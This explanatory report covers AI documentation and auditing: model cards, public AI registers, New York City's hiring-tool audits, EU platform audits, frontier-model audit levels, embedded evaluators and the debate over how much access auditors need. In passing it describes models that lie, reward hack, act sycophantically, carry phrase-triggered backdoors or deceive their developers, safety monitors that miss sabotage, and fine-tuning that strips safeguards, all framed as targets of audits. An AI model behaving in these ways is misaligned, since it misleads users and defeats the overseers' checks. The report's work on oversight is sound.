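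Mamirov and colleagues ranked developers very differently from the Transparency Index. They had three language models read the public documents for 50 AI models and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests and critical risks, such as help with weapons, made up 45 percent of the score. xAI was among the best, at around 80 percent. It did badly on the Index partly because the Index also covers data, workers and customers, and a developer can publish almost nothing about these while publishing a lot about its safety tests. The two teams also examined different material. Neither score measures whether the documents are accurate.

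Nearly every popular open-weight model has a card, but many of the cards contain little about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 percent had fields specific to safety. The study relied largely on keyword searches, however, and a keyword does not show that anyone ran a test. Many safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test or a failure. More popular models did not have fuller cards, but the cards did differ by company, with Meta and Google mentioning safety topics more often than Alibaba's Qwen team.

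*AdaQE-CG* (2026) measured how much information cards held in each field and found almost nothing under safety, ethics or performance. Mamirov and colleagues, however, found performance metrics in more than 90 percent of a sample of 100 cards, so the result depends heavily on which cards are sampled and what counts as an answer.

Some widely used products have no card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers 14 popular image and video generators, four of which (Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma) had no public card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material. The companies may well have safeguards that a parent or regulator could not learn about from a card.

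### Registers of government systems

Canada published its first government-wide AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a paper by researchers at the University of Toronto, analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 departments and agencies, out of more than 200 federal bodies. Some of the others may not use AI, but the register does not distinguish them from bodies that failed to report.

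About 44 percent of the systems were still in development and 39 percent were in use. Departments had built 43 percent themselves and bought 38 percent from outside suppliers, including 46 systems from Microsoft. Around a fifth of the systems used personal information. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data used, and others had descriptions as vague as "internal documents".

Government employees were the intended users of 86 percent of the systems. The researchers treat this as evidence that the government mostly uses AI for internal efficiency, and many entries do describe tools for translating, searching or summarising documents. But a system that only staff use can still seriously affect the public. The benefits system, for example, would be in the 86 percent because claimants never see it.

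The border agency's Fuzzy Search system flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry has almost nothing on what officers do with a flag. A reader can't tell whether officers are free to ignore it or must search the person. Across the register, entries rarely explained how much discretion staff had to depart from a system's output.

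They rarely covered staff training either, even for systems that help with medical or security decisions, where staff need to understand what a score means and recognise when it is wrong. Entries for pilots used tentative words such as "testing" and "exploring", while entries for established systems stressed accuracy and reliability, and many didn't mention the possibility of error. One system checks identity documents automatically "when certain criteria are met", but its entry plays down problems such as poor images and new kinds of fraud.

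These findings concern the entries, not the systems themselves. A department may train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it, particularly since none of the fields the researchers list covers training, human review or error rates. The figures on users, suppliers and data are firmer than the researchers' reading of the entries' tone, which is a matter of judgement. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often they agreed.

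A register can also omit a system. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years, but no entry in the register has that name. The department may have left it out or described it in other words, and an applicant who searches for "Chinook" cannot tell which. Few entries mentioned a completed impact assessment, and a separate count that the researchers cite found published government assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools.

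European governments have had trouble getting public bodies to file register entries. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. When the Dutch Court of Audit asked central government organisations in 2024 what AI they were using, they reported 433 systems, about 5 percent of which were in the public algorithm register. The Dutch figure is more useful because the auditors also established how many systems there were. Both registers have grown since. The EU's database of high-risk systems has no compliance record yet because the AI Act duties it depends on have been delayed.

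### The case for documentation and the case against

Anyone can read public documents such as model cards, and compare one developer's with another's, without a court order, a research contract or the developer's permission. Software makes this cheaper, and Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 scoring the documents for 50 models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results in one format, had collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models by June 2026.

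Good documentation takes more work to write than to read, because someone has to run the tests and track versions. But developers respond when outsiders ask specific questions. In 2024, when the Transparency Index first asked companies to submit reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators.

The main objection is that the author decides what to measure and can leave out figures such as the number of fruitless investigations. *EvalCards* (2025) describes a milder case from Google. The documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed the languages that the model "was trained to work on" without indicating whether anyone had tested it in those languages. A blog post mentioned a review by the company's safety committee but gave no concrete findings. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published test results for capabilities and risks, but too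 little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests.

A standard template takes some of that choice away from the author. Developers currently choose their own headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, includes templates for models and datasets. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would also name any earlier models that shaped the new one, for instance by generating its training data. Whoever writes the template can leave things out too, as the EU form and the Canadian register show. But if a template has a field for how many investigations found nothing in each district and an office leaves it blank, a journalist can at least see that the figure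 is missing and ask about it.

Several proposals would keep documents current. Mehta and colleagues favour building on Reward Reports, in which developers record a system's goals and how they will measure them, and keep a running log of every change they make. The proposal would add regular results on standard tests and feedback from users, including complaints. For the benefits system, this would have shown the hit rate falling from 30 to 20 percent. This approach would still rely on developers to keep the log honestly.

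Software could also write the cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tests this by comparing generated cards with human-written ones. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether a program can do the clerical work, but a generated card could closely match a human-written one and have the same gaps, since a program can't fill in results for tests that nobody ran.

Cards would also be more useful if they stated what outside evaluators were able to see. When Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own, the value of that agreement depends on whether METR could only query the model or could also read the company's internal test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) offers a scale that cards could use. At the minimal end, evaluators learn, for example, which topics the developer excluded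 from the training data and which safety measures it uses. At the comprehensive end, they get full internal evaluation reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

Cards could also state what the developer removed from an evaluator's findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends that redactions protect sensitive information but never hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Readers cannot see the redacted material, so the evaluator would have to confirm on the card that the developer followed this rule.

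## Audits: who chooses the auditor, the questions and what is published

A model card contains only the results its developer chose to include, whereas in an audit the auditor decides whether a system meets stated criteria. For the benefits system, one criterion might be that it must not flag people in any district more than 1.25 times as often as people elsewhere. It flags 10 percent of claimants in the woman's district and 5 percent of those elsewhere, so an auditor would conclude that it fails this criterion.

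Developers of frontier models more often talk about "evaluations" or "assessments" than "audits". An evaluation measures what a model does, for example how often it helps with a cyberattack. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the result with a criterion, such as a limit the developer promised to respect.

### Who hires the auditor

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, and outside firms it hires carry out external audits. Third-party auditors do not work for the organisation at all. Examples include the Australian competition regulator, which examined Trivago's hotel rankings, and journalists who test a product without asking the company.

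| | Internal | External | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The organisation | The organisation, within any legal rules | The auditor |
| What the auditor can see | Potentially everything | What the contract allows | What the law compels, or what is open to anyone |
| Who decides on publication | The organisation | The organisation, unless a law or the contract requires it | The auditor |

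Internal auditors can catch a problem before launch, but their employer can ignore them and outsiders may never hear about the problem. External auditors may lose a client if they are too critical. Third-party auditors have the most freedom but usually the least access.

Authors use these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for any outside auditor, including one the developer pays, so a company that advertises a "third-party audit" may well have hired the auditor.

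### How the scope can decide the result

Suppose the benefits office asks its auditor only whether the system's flags are correct equally often in every district. They are, so the system passes. If the office had instead asked how often claimants go through an investigation that finds nothing, the auditor would have reported a rate twice as high in the woman's district. An honest, competent auditor could write either report, so whoever chooses the question largely determines the result.

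The scope also determines which version of a system the auditor tests, on whose data and for which groups. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, publicised a favourable audit by the consultancy ORCAA. Alex Engler of Brookings objected that the audit covered only assessments for early-career applicants, which made it poor evidence about the company's other products.

A law can take the choice of question away from the audited organisation. New York City tried this with hiring software.

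### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the selection rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 30 percent and 50 percent:

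impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although an applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

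Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 45 of the women and 55 of the men score above the median. Under the rules, the auditor reports a ratio of 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82, which the employer can publish. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 6 of them are women and 14 are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

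The rules also do not require the audit to cover age or disability, or whether the people the tool prefers turn out to be good at the job. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data, even though their applicants may be very different from its own.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so these are external audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the system. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

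### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures do not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define that narrowly. A score meets the definition if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and need not publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer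 has no such tool, has classed its tool as exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may not be publishing them. Such employers have good reasons not to publish, since the ratio could help an applicant who sues, while the fine for a first violation of the city law is at most $500. Later violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each, and each day of use counts separately, but the fines add up only if somebody enforces the law.

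The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and operators failed to route 75 percent of the calls correctly. The department had received only two complaints during the audit period.

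The comparison of the 32 companies is the most useful of these findings because both reviews looked at the same employers, so a difference in samples cannot explain the gap. The violations it counts are only potential ones, which the department would still have to investigate. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants can complain about a hiring tool only if they know it assessed them, and few employers in the student survey had posted the notice that would have told them.

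The Comptroller audited the city department as a third party, had a legal right to its records and could publish without its permission. Nobody outside the employers has had comparable access to the hiring tools themselves.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce the risks from their recommendation systems. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and the fee must not depend on the result. The same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.

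The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report and any such reply within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

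The first reports came out in late 2024, and many had a negative overall opinion, which shows that firms hired by the platforms were willing to report failures. But failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so it is not very informative, and a journalist has to compare the findings duty by duty.

Even that comparison is difficult, because the Act often requires platforms to act "diligently" or "without undue delay", and most of these duties had no official benchmark. Auditors often worked from the platform's own interpretation, so two platforms could pass an audit of the same duty after meeting different standards. In some reports, auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones outsiders most wanted to know about.

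The first audit reports also appeared months after the Commission had published preliminary findings against X in July 2024. Those findings concerned X's advertising archive, its blue check marks and researchers' access to data, and the Commission fined the company €120 million over the same matters in December 2025. The audits gave the public a yearly account of every duty, including many that no regulator was examining, but the Commission did not need them to find X's breach.

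### What an audit of a frontier developer would cover

Frontier developers have mostly negotiated outside assessments one contract at a time. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms and that the developer can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

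The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model could pass every test while the company left the model's weights easy to steal or caused harm with a version it used only internally.

Because an audit can be more or less thorough, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

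- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The proposal makes this a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
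- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would leave progressively less for the auditor to take on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

Readers can use the levels to judge how far to trust a favourable finding. If an auditor at AAL-1 reports no sign that a developer trained a model on the questions used to test it, that conclusion may depend on the data the developer chose to provide. Researchers have also run experiments on how much access a sound audit needs.

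Auditors would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer held, for instance after a major update. That would prevent the problem of the benefits system's outdated model card.

To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, the proposal recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and could gain work from such a system. That is a reason to examine its case for more auditing carefully, though it also recommends rules that would constrain those organisations.

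### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants, but AI companies choose their own evaluators.

An embedded evaluator can see information that would never appear in a model card. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to employees directly. They could report a problem before a model reached the public. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to lead this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation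 capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, set out five conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The first excludes evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude with clients. On a plain reading, the condition excludes this kind of relationship.

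On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four organisations for that phase: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce had already published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve). The table compares Transluce's terms with the five conditions.

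| Condition in the experts' letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, with restrictions; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | OpenAI has chosen four |
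| Findings are public; redactions are time-limited and protect only specified interests | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Disputes can go to executives and a board committee; the published terms include no protection from lawsuits |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests and records |

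Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement lets Transluce publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least be able to see where the company limited the scope.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes different arrangements for the other evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, primarily to help OpenAI's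 own researchers, which Mowshowitz considers closer to contract work than to independent evaluation.

Testing specific claims helps outsiders because the developer has to commit to something that evidence could refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's principles likewise require a claim to name the risks and conditions it covers. But if the developer also chooses the claims, it can leave out the ones most likely to fail.

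Critics object that OpenAI has not kept its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That may happen, but "employee-like" is a poor description of the first phase, because an employee can usually follow up a rumour by asking a colleague.

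### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that lets it in?

Refusing payment from developers removes one source of pressure on an auditor. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Both are third-party evaluators by the definition used here, but they still depend on access that the developer can decline to renew.

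Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that current rules cannot deal with this pressure. The post criticizes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September letter. Bak-Coleman finds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Under this check, an evaluator could be negotiating a well-paid job at the company whose model they were testing. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces money to many of the forum's twelve members from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It also follows staff who have moved between these members and the industry.

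Some White House officials see existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating one.

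These ties are a reason for disclosure and cooling-off periods, but they do not show that any particular finding is wrong. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would also exclude much of the available expertise. The more direct remedy is to give someone other than the developer a say in who may evaluate its systems.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would go some way towards that. It would set up licensed Independent Verification Organizations, according to commentary in Fortune (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors in the House of Representatives, wants a civilian agency in charge because AI governance there "can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026). Licensing could keep out unqualified evaluators and those with conflicts of interest, which New York City's law does not do. But licensing alone would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient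 licensed organisation, so much would depend on who chooses the evaluator and who pays for the work.

### The dispute over publication

Evaluators with deep access still need permission to tell the public what they found. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, although its published principles gave developers time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

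In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

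The fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model could save a competitor a lot of money. But as another person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters, information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator who finds that a safety monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage may have to explain how the monitor works to support the finding. The company would rather keep that secret, but if it removes the explanation, readers cannot check the conclusion. Companies make similar trade-secret arguments when courts and regulators demand records.

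Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic disputed that the account fitted all its work. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

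Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because a company that can approve a report can also block it. A firm that must earn the right to publish freely also has a reason to make its first reports favorable to the company.

The terms that OpenAI's evaluators published in November are better than the October account suggested. Apollo Research may publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

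Transluce has similar rights to explain the effect of redactions, but it agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's researchers, it would report this to the committee but could not tell the public.

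## How much access an audit needs

OpenAI's outside evaluators had to negotiate over what they could see as well as what they could publish. Deeper access lets an auditor run more kinds of tests, but it also exposes more of a developer's secrets and takes more skill to use. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the answer depends heavily on what the auditor wants to find out.

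### The argument for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access to the finished system. Their argument has three steps:

1. An audit has to support conclusions about the particular system in use.
2. Only the finished model gives conclusive evidence about that system, because its training data, training procedure and untrained structure do not settle how it behaves.
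3. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the finished model, so it gives away the fewest secrets.

*Auditing AI*, an earlier blog post by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, illustrates the second step with hiring software. A developer could build either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory system from the same data, so the data alone don't show whether a system discriminates. The structure of an untrained model isn't enough either. When Twitter published the structure of its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but could not determine how the trained system would behave. The blog post compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and inspecting every part.

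Queries also have practical advantages. An auditor can invent cases that have not come up yet and run them before launch. The same test still works after the developer redesigns the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their format. Testing people this way would be far harder. In hiring, for example, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and ask them to assess a set of applications, and those people could hide their real preferences.

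The results of a black-box audit are faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the developer connects the auditor to the system it really uses and passes on the answers unchanged. Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful," though they also list manipulation of audits as a problem for future work.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

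Casper and colleagues start from what queries cannot reveal:

1. An AI system accepts far more inputs than any auditor can try.
2. Queries can therefore show that a failure exists, but they cannot show that none does.
3. Auditors who can see and change a model's internals can find failures that queries would probably miss.
4. Auditors who also have the code, data and internal test results know better where to look, and can trace a failure to its cause.
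5. Developers can give auditors this access without a large risk of leaks.

They conclude that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access.

If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 random messages and sees no serious failure, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such messages would cause one. But the chatbot may have a backdoor, meaning that someone trained it to misbehave only when a message contains a particular phrase. Millions of random messages might never include that phrase.

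With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use the results to find inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also retrain the model to look for harmful abilities, which often remain after developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards.

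Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With queries alone, an auditor checking whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers. This is stronger evidence than finding no signs in a set of conversations, although the classifier might just be too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

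Researchers weigh the risk of leaks differently. Cen and Alur worry that broad access could undermine a company's competitive advantage or help attackers. Casper and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk to a level that developers already accept from their own employees, who may leave for a competitor. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Even black-box access carries some risk. Cen and colleagues suggest a cap on queries may be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

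The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits also need internal values or documents. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful and don't claim that deeper access guarantees a good audit. The papers disagree about how much access should be the default. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add access when a particular test requires it. Casper and colleagues think a query-only audit can do harm because it may give the public unjustified confidence in a system.

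The two papers also discuss different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's hiring law, which is about average selection rates. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, which averages do not reveal.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs beyond queries. The auditor presumes, for example, that a hiring tool complies with a rule, and rejects that presumption only if the results would be unlikely for a compliant tool. The auditor can wrongly fail a tool that complies (a false positive) or pass one that does not (a false negative). The usual approach is to cap the false positive rate, often at 5 percent, and then choose the test that catches the most violations.

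Suppose the rule is that a hiring tool must select men and women at the same rate. The tool actually selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, but the auditor doesn't know this and submits 100 applications from each group. The measured gap will depend partly on which applications the auditor happens to pick. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 0.07

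The true gap of 0.10 is 1.4 standard errors. With false positives capped at 5 percent, the auditor can reject the presumption only if the measured gap is at least about two standard errors.

| Applications per group | Standard error | True gap in standard errors | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.4 | About 30% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 2.9 | About 82% |

With the smaller sample, an honest auditor would pass this tool about 70 percent of the time.

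The rule's tolerance matters as much as the sample size. If the rule allows a gap of up to 0.05, the auditor must show a gap larger than that. The true gap of 0.10 exceeds the limit by 0.05, which is only 1.4 standard errors with 400 applications per group. The auditor would need 1,600 per group to get back to 2.9 standard errors.

In both versions, the auditor can answer the question by running more queries, without looking inside the tool. Cen and Alur similarly conclude that black-box access may be enough for New York City's bias audits if the auditor knows what the pool of applicants looks like, because the law addresses the tool's results and not how the tool produces them.

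If the auditor presumes that the tool complies with the rule, the auditor has to prove a violation. The employer then has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves one. If the auditor instead presumes a violation, the employer has to supply enough data to show that the tool complies.

New York City's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption the audit should test. Cen and Alur point out that this requirement may be impossible to meet, because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. If the presumption is that the tool complies, no amount of data from the employer can produce a statistically significant finding that it does.

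The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of criteria an auditor checks. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fully compliant system, and each test has a 5 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent.

### Experiments on access, queries and computing power

The calculation above works for selection rates, but an auditor can't use it to work out how much white-box access would help to catch a developer that cheats or a chatbot that lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho investigated this with experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Cen also co-wrote the argument for black-box access as the minimum.

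The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job on three tasks:

- **Fairness:** estimate the gap between the rates at which a classifier gives a positive prediction to two groups.
- **Swapped answers:** detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor submitted.
- **Lies:** detect when a language model's reply is a lie.

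They varied how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries or conversations it had, and the probe's size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

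For fairness, the measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. If the true gap is 0.10 and the probe estimates 0.15, the error is 0.05. For the other two tasks, the measure was AUROC. For lies, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

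| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries or conversations | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC starts at 0.50; the raw score adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
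| Lies | Four language models | The first hidden layer the probe sees adds 0.13 to AUROC; each further one adds 0.01 or less | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The fairness result fits the hiring example. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can calculate it from the outputs alone. The benefit of a larger probe is probably specific to this method, because the probes had to learn how to estimate a gap. A real auditor can subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

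Access may matter more for other questions about bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor changes the values a language model computes internally and observes how its predictions respond. The method often revealed substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test had found little. A different way of varying the inputs then exposed the same risk, so an auditor could have found the bias through queries alone, but only by thinking of the right ones.

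### Catching swapped answers

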